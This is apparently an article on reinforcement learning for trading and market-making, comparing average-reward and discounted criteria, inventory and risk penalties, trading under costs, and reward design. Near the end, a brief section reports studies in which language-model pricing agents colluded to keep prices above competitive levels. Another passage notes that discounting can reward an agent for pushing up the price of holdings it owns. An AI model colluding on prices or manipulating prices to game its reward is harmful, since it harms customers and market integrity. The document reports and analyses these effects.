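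| Distance of both quotes at zero inventory | $1.35 | $1.44 |
| Distance of the remaining quote at +1 or −1 | $0.65 | $0.56 |
| Share of time with no inventory | 50% | 55% |
| Average profit per minute before the penalty | $0.520 | $0.518 |

Inventory has a negative relative value even when φ is zero, because a market maker at its limit can serve only one kind of customer. With the penalty, the market maker quotes less competitively when it has no inventory and more competitively to reduce inventory it holds. This lowers its profit by less than half a percent. Nearly all of the fall in g from 0.520 to 0.473 comes from the penalty itself, which averages about 4.5 cents a minute.

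The last two rows are calculated from the long-run share of time spent at each inventory. With φ = 0.1, trades occur at a total rate of 0.473 a minute when the market maker has no inventory and 0.573 a minute when it has some. In the long run it must leave zero inventory as often as it returns, so it spends 55% of its time with no inventory. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise interprets the gain as the reward per step once a system has reached its steady state.

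Cao and colleagues also study a discounted version of the market maker's problem, in which the weight on future rewards declines continuously. They prove that as the discount rate falls to zero, the rate times the discounted value tends to g from every starting inventory. The difference in discounted value between two inventories tends to the difference in h. Solving the discounted equation for the three-inventory example with φ = 0.1 shows how quickly these quantities converge.

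| Discount rate per minute | Rate × value, starting at zero inventory | Rate × value, starting at +1 or −1 | Quote distance at zero inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4913 | 0.4509 | $1.404 |
| 1% | 0.4746 | 0.4703 | $1.438 |
| 0.1% | 0.4729 | 0.4724 | $1.442 |
| Limit | 0.4727 | 0.4727 | $1.443 |

Even a discount rate of 10% a minute changes the quote by only 4 cents, because this market maker rarely holds inventory for more than a few minutes. Discounting has little effect when an action's consequences end long before the discount weights have fallen much.

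Tight inventory limits reduce this market maker's profit far more than discounting does. With no limits and no penalty, it would quote at 1/κ on both sides and earn 2λ/(eκ), or $0.736 a minute. Cao and colleagues' numerical example allows inventories from −30 to 30, with one buyer and one seller per second, a κ of 10 per dollar and a φ of only 0.00001. The average reward is $0.07297 a second, less than 1% below the $0.07358 it would be without limits or a penalty.

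### Reasons to discount

Designers discount for three different reasons, which call for very different values of β.

One reason to discount future profit is that money now is worth more than money later. The discount factor β then follows from an interest rate. At 2% a year, with 252 trading days, β is 0.99992 per day. The weights β^t add up to 1/(1−β), a common measure of how far ahead an agent looks. At 2% interest, the sum is about 12,700 trading days, or 50 years. With β = 0.99 per step, it is only 100 steps, and the first 100 rewards have 63% of the total weight. This amounts to an interest rate of about 1,160% a year if a step is one day, and the agent looks only about 100 seconds ahead if a step is one second. An interest rate therefore rarely justifies β = 0.99 in trading.

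People don't always discount at a constant rate. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods ahead a weight such as 1/(1 + t). An agent with these weights prefers $1 now to $1.10 next period, but prefers $1.10 in 366 periods to $1 in 365. Once 365 periods have passed, it will prefer the $1. With the weights β^t, the ratio between consecutive weights is always β, so waiting cannot reverse the choice. For most other weights, the actions in today's best plan depend on the date as well as the state.

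A second reason is that trading may end at an unknown time. In that case 1−β is the chance of stopping in each period, so a β of 0.99 would suit an agent expected to last 100 periods. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this representation may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the agent's state or actions. It often does in trading, because a firm is more likely to shut down an agent after a large loss. A constant β gives the agent no incentive to take smaller positions to avoid being shut down.

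The remaining reason to discount is that it makes computation easier. With β below one, the discounted total of bounded rewards is finite, and each round of dynamic programming multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most β. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most about 690 rounds with β = 0.99, but could take 88,000 with β = 0.99992.

Learning from experience also becomes noisier as β rises. If each period's profit has independent noise with a standard deviation of $100, the discounted sum has a standard deviation of $709 at β = 0.99 and about $8,000 at β = 0.99992. The difference in value between two actions often changes much less, so it becomes harder to detect. Moghimi and colleagues note that values of β near one can make learning slow and unstable.

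If a designer sets the discount factor β to 0.99 only to speed up learning, the agent still behaves as though it had a 1% chance of shutting down in every period. The designer should then judge the resulting policy by its average profit, or by its profit discounted at the owner's actual rate. How much a low β changes a trader's positions depends mainly on trading costs.

### Why exponential utility changes the policy over time

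Under both criteria, an agent with the penalized reward can use a stationary policy, one that depends on its state but not on the date. Under the discounted criterion, all rewards from period t onward share the factor β^t. Dividing by it gives the problem the agent faced at the start, so the same action is best in the same state. The average criterion has no discount factor, so this division is unnecessary.

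Exponential utility behaves differently, even though the penalty in each period comes from it. Suppose the agent maximizes the certainty equivalent of its discounted profits,

−(1/γ) · ln E[exp(−γ·(profit(0) + β·profit(1) + β²·profit(2) + …))].

Profits already earned do not affect the agent's choice. From period t onward, the exponent is −γβ^t times the sum of the remaining profits, discounted to period t. The agent therefore acts as though its risk aversion were γβ^t, which declines toward zero as t grows.

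Take the trader with a constant signal of $0.50, noise of $10 that follows a bell curve, a γ of 0.001 and free trading. Discounting multiplies expected profit by β^t, but it multiplies variance by β^(2t). The certainty equivalent of the profit from period t is therefore

β^t·xp − (γ/2)·β^(2t)·σ²x²,

and the best position is p/(γβ^tσ²). With the penalized reward, both terms have the factor β^t and the position is always 5 shares. With exponential utility and β = 0.99, the trader starts with 5 shares, holds 10 after 69 periods and about 116,000 after 1,000. If β represents interest at 2% a year, its position takes 35 years to double, which is harmless. If the designer chose 0.99 to make learning easier, the growth has no justification.

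*Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example in which the best policy changes over time. Every second period, an agent enters a lottery with a prize of 7, paid one period later. It can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, enter for free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20% chance. Its risk aversion is 1 and its discount factor β is 0.95. In the first lottery, the agent values receiving 1 with the 20% chance at 1.22, and paying 1 for the 80% chance at 0.60. By the fifth lottery, its effective risk aversion has fallen to 0.66, and paying is slightly better. The best policy is to receive 1 in the first four lotteries and pay 1 in every later one. This policy is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy, which always pays.

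In problems with finitely many states and actions, such an agent always has an optimal policy that stops changing after some date. By then its effective risk aversion is so small that one stationary policy stays optimal, and this policy is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. The trader's position never settles because there is no best position without risk aversion or a cap on positions.

A β close to one delays the change but doesn't prevent it. With β = 0.999, the agent in the lottery example starts to pay after roughly 400 periods. If it maximizes long-run average exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of total reward over T periods divided by T, its risk aversion stays at 1 and it always takes the sure payment. Bäuerle and colleagues show that, under suitable mixing conditions and for β close enough to one, using the discounted policy's first decision rule in every period is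 optimal for this average. The rule the discounted agent eventually settles on may not be optimal for it.

### Averages over many runs and over one

Both criteria use expectations, which are averages over many imagined runs, but an owner usually has only one run. A reward process is called ergodic if the average reward across many runs at the same date (the ensemble average) equals the average reward over the whole of one run (the time average). *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines when the two averages agree.

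Consider a fixed policy in a problem with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the move from one state to the next. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run if the policy has a single set of states that it keeps revisiting and doesn't go through them in a fixed cycle. Their time average then equals g with probability one. The inventory of the three-inventory market maker meets these conditions. Price noise adds gains and losses, but they average out over time because inventory is bounded.

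The agreement can take many periods to appear. In the earlier variance example, the trader averages $10 of profit a period, with a long-run variance of 11,905 per period. Over 100 periods, its average profit has a standard deviation of about $10.90, which is larger than the $10 average. Over 10,000 periods, the standard deviation is $1.09.

The average profit in a single run can also differ permanently from the expected average. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two exchanges an agent will trade on forever, and the agent earns $2 a period on one and nothing on the other. The expected average is $1 a period, but every run averages either $2 or $0.

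Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a direct route in 10 steps or a safe one in 20. It earns 100 points per delivery minus one per step, but each trip on the direct route has a 1% chance of destroying it. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that keeps taking the direct route is almost certain to be destroyed eventually, so its long-run average is zero, while the safe route earns 4 points per step. A robot that maximizes the long-run average therefore takes the safe route. A robot that discounts with β = 0.999 per step still takes the direct route, and switches to the safe one only if β is closer to one, such as 0.9999.

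The agreement also fails, less obviously, when wealth compounds. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, an agent starts with $100 and can bet any fraction of its wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails takes away 40%. If the agent bets everything each time, its expected wealth grows by 5% a round, to about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a run with 50 of each ends with 52 cents. Almost all of the expected wealth comes from a few extremely lucky runs, and the chance of being in one of them shrinks toward zero as the game goes on.

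The theorem does not apply because each reward depends on the wealth that earlier rewards produced. Adding wealth to the state makes the next reward depend only on the current state and the coin flip, but wealth never settles into a steady pattern. Baumann and colleagues report that proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also learned policies that lost money in this game.

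The agreement returns if the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth and the agent bets a constant fraction of its wealth, as in the derivation of the Kelly formula. The average reward is then about −5.3% a round for an agent that bets everything. It is highest, at about 0.6%, for an agent that bets a quarter of its wealth, which is the Kelly fraction for this game. The agreement also returns if the agent, like the trading desk discussed earlier, doesn't compound its profits. If it stakes a fixed $100 each round and its owner covers any losses, its average profit converges to $5 a round.

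## When the choice of criterion changes the position

When trading is free, the agent holds the same position whether it maximizes the long-run average or a discounted sum with any discount factor. The two criteria lead to different positions only if today's position affects later rewards. This can happen when trading is costly, the agent's trades move the price, inventory is slow to change, or rivals respond.

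### Why the criteria agree when trading is free

Without trading costs, the trader's expected reward in one period is xp − (γ/2)σ²x². Completing the square gives

xp − (γ/2)σ²x² = p²/(2γσ²) − (γ/2)σ²·(x − p/(γσ²))².

The first term depends only on the signal, which the trader cannot influence. The second term is zero at the cost-free target, p/(γσ²), and negative at every other position. A trader that holds any other position therefore loses some of that period's reward and gains nothing in other periods.

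The discounted criterion multiplies the reward in period t by β^t, and the average criterion multiplies every reward by 1/T. All these weights are positive, so a policy that earns the most in every period also has the highest weighted total. Therefore, holding the cost-free target in every period is best under both criteria and for every β.

The argument doesn't depend on the quadratic penalty. Whenever the position affects only the current reward, the agent can maximize each period's reward separately, so even an agent with β = 0, which counts only the current period, chooses the best policy. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen similarly observe that an investor with no trading costs needs to consider only current opportunities and can ignore how quickly its signals fade.

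### How fast to trade when trading is costly

Now suppose that moving from position y to position x costs (c/2)(x − y)². To keep the formulas short, set σ = 1. For any other σ, replace γ with γσ² throughout.

The trader starts a period with the position y that it held in the previous one, observes the signal p, and chooses a new position x. Let V(y, p) be the best discounted total it can expect from that point on. Dynamic programming gives

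V(y, p) = max over x of { xp − (γ/2)x² − (c/2)(x − y)² + β·E[V(x, next signal)] }.

V is a quadratic function, as explained earlier. The value of starting with one more share is the slope of V with respect to y, which is linear:

slope = Bp − Ay.

A and B are numbers still to be found. The next signal is sp on average, so a trader that chooses x can expect a slope of sBp − Ax next period.

At the best x, the gain from one more share is zero:

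p − γx − c(x − y) + β(sBp − Ax) = 0.

The terms are the signal, the extra penalty, the extra trading cost, and the discounted value of having the share next period. Solving for x gives

x = [cy + (1 + βsB)p]/(c + γ + βA).

The trader thus keeps a fraction 1 − ω = c/(c + γ + βA) of its old position, where ω is the trading rate.

A second equation comes from changing y while keeping x the same. If the trader had started with one more share, it would have needed to buy one less, which would have saved c(x − y). This saving is the slope, so

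Bp − Ay = c(x − y).

Substituting the formula for x and comparing the terms in y gives A = cω. Comparing the terms in p gives B = (1 − ω)(1 + βsB). Putting A = cω into the definition of 1 − ω leaves

(1 − ω)(c + γ + βcω) = c,

which multiplies out to

βcω² + (c + γ − βc)ω − γ = 0.

The positive solution is the trading rate. It depends on β and on the ratio of γσ² to c, but not on the persistence s.

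For the average criterion, the relative value h replaces V, and the equation also contains the gain g. Since g is a constant, it doesn't affect the choice of x. The same formulas therefore hold with β = 1.

Persistence affects the position that the trader moves toward, which Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen call the aim. The rule for x is equivalent to

x = y + ω·(aim − y), where aim = ψ·p/γ and ψ = [1 − β(1 − ω)]/[1 − βs(1 − ω)].

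Each period, the trader closes a fraction ω of the gap between its position and its aim, which is the cost-free target p/γ scaled down by ψ.

The aim is smaller than the target because the trader keeps part of each share it buys while the expected target shrinks. The trader removes a fraction ω of its old position each period, so (1 − ω)^n of a share remains after n periods. By then, the expected target is s^n of its current size. The trader should therefore aim for an average of the current target and the expected future ones, with the target n periods ahead weighted in proportion to β^n(1 − ω)^n. This average equals ψ times the current target.

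### What a short-sighted trader does wrong

The table compares traders that use four discount factors, all judged by the long-run average, with c = 1, γ = 0.1 and a persistence of 0.9. The signal has a standard deviation of 10 cents, and amounts are in cents per period.

| β | Trading rate | Aim, as share of target | Profit before costs | Trading cost | Penalty | Average reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
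| 1 | 27.0% | 79% | 6.20 | 0.76 | 2.34 | 3.10 | – |
| 0.9 | 24.0% | 82% | 6.25 | 0.70 | 2.46 | 3.09 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 93% | 5.91 | 0.44 | 2.63 | 2.85 | 8% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 100% | 5.00 | 0.24 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 23% |

These averages follow from the rule x = ay + kp, where a = 1 − ω and k = ωψ/γ. If the signal has variance v, then in the long run

- average profit before costs = kv/(1 − as)
- average squared position = k²v(1 + as)/[(1 − a²)(1 − as)]
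- average squared trade = 2k²v(1 − s)/[(1 + a)(1 − as)].

The trader with β = 0 trades too slowly because it compares the full cost of a trade with only one period of benefit. It also aims for positions that are too large because it doesn't account for how the signal will fade. Its penalty is almost the same as the β = 1 trader's, so it takes about as much risk, but it often holds its positions at the wrong time. The correlation between its position and its signal is 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the β = 1 trader. It saves about half a cent a period in trading costs but gives up 1.2 cents of profit.

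The two mistakes are easiest to see after a single signal. Suppose both traders start with no position, and a signal appears, then fades by exactly 10% each period. The table gives each trader's position after a number of trades, as a percentage of the initial cost-free target.

| Trades so far | Cost-free target | Position, β = 1 | Position, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 21% | 9% |
| 5 | 66% | 48% | 30% |
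| 10 | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 27% |

The trader with β = 0 buys late, so it misses much of the profit while the signal is strong. It then sells late, and after 20 trades it holds about twice the cost-free target.

Costs largely determine how much this matters. With c = 0.1, the trader with β = 0 loses only about 1% of the best average reward. With c = 10, it loses 67%, and even the trader with β = 0.9 loses 5%. It helps to compare 1/(1 − β), the number of periods an agent looks ahead, with 1/ω, the number of periods it needs to adjust its position. With c = 1, the best trader needs about four periods to adjust, so looking ahead 10 periods (β = 0.9) is nearly enough, and with β = 0.99 the loss is below 0.01%.

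A designer can also correct a short-sighted trader by changing its reward. With c set to 0.343 and γ to 0.127 in its reward, the trader with β = 0 trades 27.0% of the way toward 79% of the true target, exactly like the trader with β = 1. But the designer must solve the long-run problem first to calculate those two numbers, and the correction works for only one value of persistence.

### Two published versions of the rule

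Chaouki and colleagues give the rule for the average criterion. They write the trading cost as Γ times the squared trade and the penalty as λx², so Γ is c/2 and λ is γσ²/2. Their trading rate is

ω = (z/2)·(√(z² + 4) − z), where z = √(λ/Γ).

With σ = 1, z² equals γ/c. Setting β = 1 in the quadratic equation and dividing by c gives ω² + z²ω − z² = 0, whose positive solution is the same formula. The paper's scaling factor, ω/[1 − s(1 − ω)], also equals ψ at β = 1. The paper gives a second expression for ω that mistakenly has 4/z instead of 4/z². With the paper's settings, λ = 0.3 and Γ = 1, the correct trading rate is 42%, while the misprinted expression gives 52%.

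Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen use a discounted sum, but they discount profit and the risk penalty one period more than trading costs, because an investor pays for a trade today and earns the price change tomorrow. Dividing their objective by β shows that this is equivalent to raising c to c/β. In the example, the trading rate is 22.8% instead of 24.0% at β = 0.9, and 8.4% instead of 14.8% at β = 0.5. At β = 0, their investor never trades, because they would pay the cost of a trade and give no weight to its profit.

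Discounting barely changes the trading rate at realistic interest rates. In their test on commodity futures, the ratio of γσ² to c is 0.002 and the discount rate is 2% a year. The trading rate is then 4.4% a day, the same to one decimal place as under the average criterion. With a daily discount factor of β = 0.99, it would be 3.9%.

### Signals that fade at different speeds

Most traders combine several signals. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen solve this problem for any number of signals and assets. When trading costs are proportional to the assets' covariance matrix, the trading rate is a single number, as in the example. The cost-free target is the sum of the signals' contributions, and the aim scales down each contribution more the faster its signal fades.

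With c = 1, γ = 0.1 and β = 1, a signal with a persistence of 0.5 keeps 43% of its weight in the aim, one with 0.9 keeps 79%, and one with 0.99 keeps 97%. Two signals that predict the same price change for the next period can therefore lead to very different trades. The more persistent signal should get more weight because the trader will still hold much of what it buys after the other has disappeared.

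The one-period rule from the example (β = 0) maximizes the current reward after costs and gives both signals full weight. Its designer can make it trade faster by understating the trading cost. But Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen show that when signals fade at different speeds, no choice of γ and c makes the rule match the best policy. The designer would also have to shrink the forecasts that fade quickly.

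The researchers tested the rule on 15 commodity futures, including crude oil, gold and coffee, with daily prices from January 1996 to January 2009. The five-day and one-year signals predicted that past price moves would continue, and the five-year signal predicted that they would reverse. The signals' half-lives were 2.4, 206 and 700 days, respectively. For trading costs, they used an earlier estimate that a trade of 1.59% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%.

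With these costs, the best policy keeps only about 15% of the five-day signal's weight, but 93% of the one-year signal's and 98% of the five-year signal's. A one-period rule with the true cost would close only 0.2% of the gap to the cost-free target each day. The researchers tested ten faster trading rates, from 1% to 10% a day, to give the one-period approach a better chance.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs | After costs, with costs doubled |
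|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-free target | 0.83 | −9.84 | −10.11 |
| Best long-run policy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| One-period rule, 10% a day | 0.63 | −0.41 | −1.45 |
| One-period rule, best rate | 0.52–0.58 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| One-period rule, 1% a day | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen put the advantage over the best one-period rule at about 20%, although the rounded ratios of 0.58 and 0.46 give 26%. The one-period rule follows the five-day signal too closely. At a high trading rate it spends too much trading on that signal, and at a low rate it is also slow to act on the other two signals.

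All the strategies benefited from forecasts fitted to the test data, so the comparison between them is more reliable than their individual ratios. But the comparison depends heavily on the five-day signal, which was the least robust of the three. The signal's effect changed direction in some versions of the forecast.

### Fees and position caps

The trader in the example trades every period because, under quadratic costs, the cost per share approaches zero as the trade gets smaller. With a fixed fee f per share, the first share costs as much as any other, so the trader should not trade to close small gaps. In *Optimal Multi-Asset Trading with Linear Costs*, Emschwiller, Petit and Bouchaud (2020) contrast the smooth trading that is best under quadratic costs with the discontinuous trading that is best under such fees.

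With the quadratic penalty, the best policy under a fixed fee has a no-trade band. The trader does nothing while its position is inside the band. When the signal moves the band so that the position is outside it, the trader moves only to the nearest edge, because going further would gain less than the fee. The exact edges are complicated, so Chaouki and colleagues approximate the band with one of constant width centered on the cost-free target, and find the width by numerical search.

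One more share adds p − γσ²x to the current reward. When β = 0, the trader buys only while this exceeds f and sells only while it is below −f, so it leaves its position unchanged within a band of f/(γσ²) shares on either side of the cost-free target. A trader that values later periods also counts the profit a share will earn after the first period, so if it starts with no position, a weaker signal is enough to make it trade.

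When a hard cap M replaces the penalty, the band becomes a threshold. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* derives it for a long-run objective by working backward from a final date. Let G(p) be the value of holding one more share when the signal is p. It consists of the immediate profit p and the expected value of the extra share next period, for which there are three possibilities:

- If the next signal is above the threshold q, the trader would buy the share anyway, so already having it saves the fee and is worth f.
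- If the next signal is below −q, the trader must sell the share, so having it is worth −f.
- If the next signal is between −q and q, the trader does nothing and the share is worth G at the new signal.

The trader should buy when G(p) is at least f, so the threshold q solves G(q) = f. This calculation doesn't depend on how many shares the trader already has, so if buying one share is worthwhile, buying up to the cap is too. The trader therefore goes straight from −M to M when the signal passes q.

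Ignoring the future makes the threshold too high. A trader with β = 0 buys only if the next period's profit covers the fee, so its threshold is f. The long-run threshold is never higher than f, because a signal above zero is more likely to be followed by another positive signal than by a negative one.

Counting all the profit that the signal predicts also usually makes the threshold too low. A share held forever earns p + sp + s²p + …, or p/(1 − s), on average, and comparing this total with the fee gives a threshold of f(1 − s). But the trader will sell the share if the signal reverses, and it may do better to wait for a stronger signal before buying.

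Emschwiller and colleagues describe how the best threshold moves between these two extremes. If signals are very weak compared with the fee, the threshold is close to f(1 − s), because the trader changes its position so rarely that it collects nearly all the predicted profit. If the signal's random changes are about as large as the fee or larger, the threshold is close to f. In between, it is approximately

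q = (1.5·f·w)^(1/3),

where w is the variance of the signal's unpredictable changes. The cube root means that doubling the fee raises the threshold by only 26%.

In the capped market that Chaouki and colleagues simulated, the signal has a persistence of 0.9 and the fee is four times the signal's standard deviation. The cube-root formula gives a threshold of about one standard deviation. The hold-forever calculation gives 0.4 standard deviations, so the trader would switch too often. With β = 0, the threshold is four standard deviations. A normally distributed signal is that large in only about one period in 16,000, so this trader would hardly ever trade.

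With many assets, the trade in each one depends on the rest of the portfolio as well as the signal. Emschwiller and colleagues study a large portfolio with a cap on the position in each asset and a quadratic penalty on the risk of the whole portfolio. When that penalty is small, the threshold for each asset changes linearly with the portfolio's exposure to the overall market. If the portfolio would already lose from a general fall in prices, the trader needs a stronger signal to buy more.

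### When the agent moves the price

So far, short-sightedness has made the trader trade too little. It can also make the trader trade too much if its trades have a lasting effect on the price, because the trader values its whole position at the market price.

Suppose an agent owns 100 shares and buys 10 more, which pushes the price up by 10 cents. It pays an average of 5 cents above the old price for the new shares. Its old shares gain $10 in market value and its new ones gain 50 cents, so it records a profit of $10.50. If the price then returns to its old level while the agent holds all 110 shares, it loses $11, for a net loss of 50 cents.

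Under the average criterion, repeating such purchases lowers an agent's average reward. Under the discounted criterion, the profit has more weight than the loss because it comes first. If the whole price effect disappears in the next period, the purchase looks profitable when β is below about 0.955. If only 10% of the remaining effect disappears each period, it looks profitable even at β = 0.99, because the discounted loss is $9.99 and the gain is $10.50. A designer who uses discounting to make learning easier could therefore reward an agent for inflating the price of what it already owns.

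Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen include these gains and losses in an extension of their model. The investor still trades toward an aim, but the aim also depends on how far its earlier trades have moved the price. If the price effect is entirely persistent, the cost depends on the total amount bought, so the investor has less reason to spread out its purchases and makes a larger first trade than if the effect were entirely temporary. Chan and colleagues derive approximate formulas for when the lasting effect is small.

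### Slow-changing inventory

A market maker depends on customers to change its inventory, so today's trade can affect its penalty for a long time. How much discounting matters depends on how long the market maker waits for customers to trade.

In the earlier three-inventory example, with one buyer and one seller a minute, a discount rate of 10% a minute lowered the quote distance at zero inventory by only 4 cents. If one of each arrives every ten minutes instead, with the same penalty coefficient of 0.1, the same equations give a distance of $2.20 under the average criterion but only $1.66 with the 10% discount rate. The discounting market maker is too willing to take on inventory because it gives little weight to the penalty it will incur while waiting to trade out of the position.

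### Rivals that can retaliate

Patience can also help rivals keep prices high. Suppose two market makers each earn $10 a period while both keep wide spreads. If one undercuts the other, it earns $14 once, and then competition reduces both to $6 a period. Such an arrangement lasts only if the immediate gain from breaking it does not exceed the discounted loss from punishment (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*). Here, that requires β to be at least 0.5. Under the average criterion, the one-time $4 gain has no weight, so permanent punishment always deters undercutting. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave language models that set prices in a simulated market a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a patient and an impatient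 one 10% more, and two impatient ones about the competitive price. With a different model, GPT-5-mini, the figures were 57% above, 36% above and 29% below, so the instruction to ignore the future may have done more than remove the incentive to collude. Collusion does not always depend on patience. In simulations of learning speculators, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that a higher discount factor increased collusion when the agents had learned to punish each other, but had little effect when their high profits came from a learning bias that made them trade too cautiously. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, kept the discount factor at 0.95 and varied whether agents always faced the same rival. Keeping the same rival raised profits, averaged over training, by 27%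 of the gap between competitive and monopoly levels. Prices also rose when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not punish a cut, which suggests that a lower β would not reliably prevent high prices.

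## Putting the penalty into the reward of a learning agent

A learning agent receives one number after each step, so its designer has to turn the penalized objective into a formula for that number. More than one formula works, because the average and discounted criteria depend only on expected rewards. Two rewards with the same expected value for every state and action therefore have the same best policy, but one can be noisier, so the agent may need more experience to find that policy.

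### Penalizing variance or squared profit

The most direct formula subtracts the variance penalty itself:

reward = profit − (γ/2)σ²x².

The designer needs an estimate of σ² to calculate it. An alternative uses only the profit that the agent actually made:

reward = profit − (γ/2)·profit².

Ritter (2017), in *Machine Learning for Trading*, derives this version from the expected utility of final wealth. He assumes that returns follow one of a family of distributions, including the bell curve and some with fatter tails, for which the investor can maximize the mean of final wealth minus γ/2 times its variance. He also assumes that profits in different periods are independent. The variance of final wealth is then the sum of the variances of each period's profit, so each period can have its own reward. (The trader's persistent signal violates this assumption, which is why the penalty omitted part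 of the long-run variance in the earlier example.)

Variance measures deviations from the mean, so Ritter's full formula subtracts (γ/2)·(profit − m)², where m is an estimate of average profit. This is circular, because average profit depends on the policy, the policy depends on the reward, and the reward depends on m. Ritter suggests setting m to zero at first and switching to the observed average once the agent's estimates have settled.

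Setting m to zero overstates the variance, but usually not by much. If trading is free, profit is x(p + ε), and its square is x²(p² + 2pε + ε²). The middle term averages zero, so the expected penalty is

(γ/2)x²(σ² + p²).

With a signal p of $0.50, noise σ of $10 and a γ of 0.001, the extra p² increases the penalty by 0.25%. The best position is p/(γ(σ² + p²)), or 4.99 shares instead of 5. The difference is large only when the signal is comparable in size to the noise. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio shrank positions in the same way in an earlier example.

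The penalty on squared profit is also noisier than the variance penalty. For an agent with 5 shares, the variance penalty is $1.25 in every period. The squared-profit penalty has about the same average, but it is close to zero when the price barely moves and $11.25 when the price moves by $30. If the noise in the price is normally distributed, the standard deviation of this penalty is about 1.4 times its average, or $1.77, and it is larger if the noise has fatter tails.

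At this position, the extra noise hardly matters because both rewards also contain the profit, which has a standard deviation of $50. The noise matters more when the agent tries large positions during training. With 100 shares, the standard deviation is $1,000 for the profit and about $710 for the squared-profit penalty alone.

Squaring profit also penalizes large gains. With γ at 0.001, the reward increases with profit only up to $1,000, and a profit of $3,000 gives a reward of −$1,500. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a known drawback of variance as a measure of risk. Under the variance penalty, by contrast, a larger profit from the same position always brings a larger reward, although the penalty still rises with the chance of a gain as much as with the chance of a loss.

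A designer who penalizes squared profit doesn't need a formula for the variance. A portfolio of 100 assets has 5,050 different variances and covariances, but only one profit per period, and the square of that profit reflects all the correlations. An option's risk is also hard to summarize in a single σ², because the option's sensitivity to the share price keeps changing. Kolm and Ritter (2020) use reinforcement learning to hedge a book of options, which means trading to offset the options' risk. Their agent learns the hedge with the lowest variance, allowing for trading costs, and their method doesn't require any assumption about the form of those costs.

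For a single asset with a long price history, the variance penalty is usually the better choice. Before training starts, a designer can estimate σ² to within about 10% from 200 normally distributed price changes, or 1.4% from 10,000. An agent with the squared-profit penalty has to learn the same thing from its own profits. The variance penalty is also a known quadratic function of the position, and Halperin and colleagues note that a quadratic reward simplifies learning so much that the designer may not need a neural network.

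### Why each reward includes the change in market value

A designer could set the agent's reward to the cash it receives minus the cash it pays. An agent that bought 100 shares at $50 would then get an immediate reward of −$5,000 and recover the money only when it sold. If its signal predicted a gain of 2 cents per share, it would have to detect an expected profit of $2 among cash flows thousands of times larger. If the price fell while the agent held the shares, the loss would not affect its reward until the sale, perhaps hundreds of steps after the purchase that caused it.

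Adding the change in the market value of the position to each reward solves this problem. The agent now gains or loses nothing by buying at the market price, and it sees the effect of each price change immediately. Over a whole trading episode, the added terms are

[x(1)S(1) − x(0)S(0)] + [x(2)S(2) − x(1)S(1)] + … = x(T)S(T) − x(0)S(0),

where x(t) is now the position held at time t and S(t) is the market price at that time. The starting value is the same for every policy. If the agent sells everything at the end, the final value is zero, and otherwise the designer has to count the remaining inventory under either reward. The total reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as before.

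Cheridito and Weiss use this reward and identify it as a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer can choose any function of the state, called the potential, and adds its change to each reward. Here the potential is the market value of the inventory. The method also works under the long-run average criterion if the expected value of the holdings grows more slowly than T.

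With discounting, the changes cancel only if the designer multiplies the new potential by β before subtracting the old one. Suppose β is 0.99 and an agent buys a share for $50, then sells it for $50 after 100 periods. Its discounted cash flow is −50 + 0.366 × 50, a loss of $31.70. Its discounted profit, using the ordinary change in market value, is zero. The two rewards have different best policies. A designer who discounts only to make learning easier should use profit, because discounted cash flow would make the agent behave as though it paid 1% interest per period on everything it owned.

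The squared-profit penalty doesn't work unless positions are valued at market prices, because the squared cash flows from buying and selling do not cancel. Squaring the cash flow in the 100-share purchase would give a penalty of $12,500 for buying the shares and none for holding them while the price collapsed.

### A test against known best policies

Chaouki and colleagues tested whether agents can learn from such rewards in three simulated markets where the researchers knew the best policy or a close approximation. These reference policies were described earlier. The first market has quadratic trading costs and a quadratic penalty, and its reference policy trades partway toward an aim. The second has a fixed fee per share and a quadratic penalty, and its reference policy uses a no-trade band. The third has a fixed fee per share and a hard cap on positions, and its reference policy uses a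 threshold to switch between the largest positions.

The agents used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm with two neural networks. The actor chooses a trade from the current position and signal, and the critic estimates the total future reward of that trade. Training adjusts the critic to match observed rewards and the actor to choose trades with higher estimates. The agents explore by adding random amounts to their trades.

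The researchers trained 16 agents per market, each with a different random seed, and tested each one on ten new runs of 5,000 steps. They did this with two versions of the reward. One used the signal p in place of the realized price change, which removes the noise without changing the expected reward. The other kept the noise, as an agent in a real market would experience it. The table gives average results per step. The penalty is the difference between profit and penalized reward.

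| Market | Measure | Reference | Agents trained without noise | Agents trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost, quadratic penalty | Profit | 1.298 | 1.237 | 1.295 |
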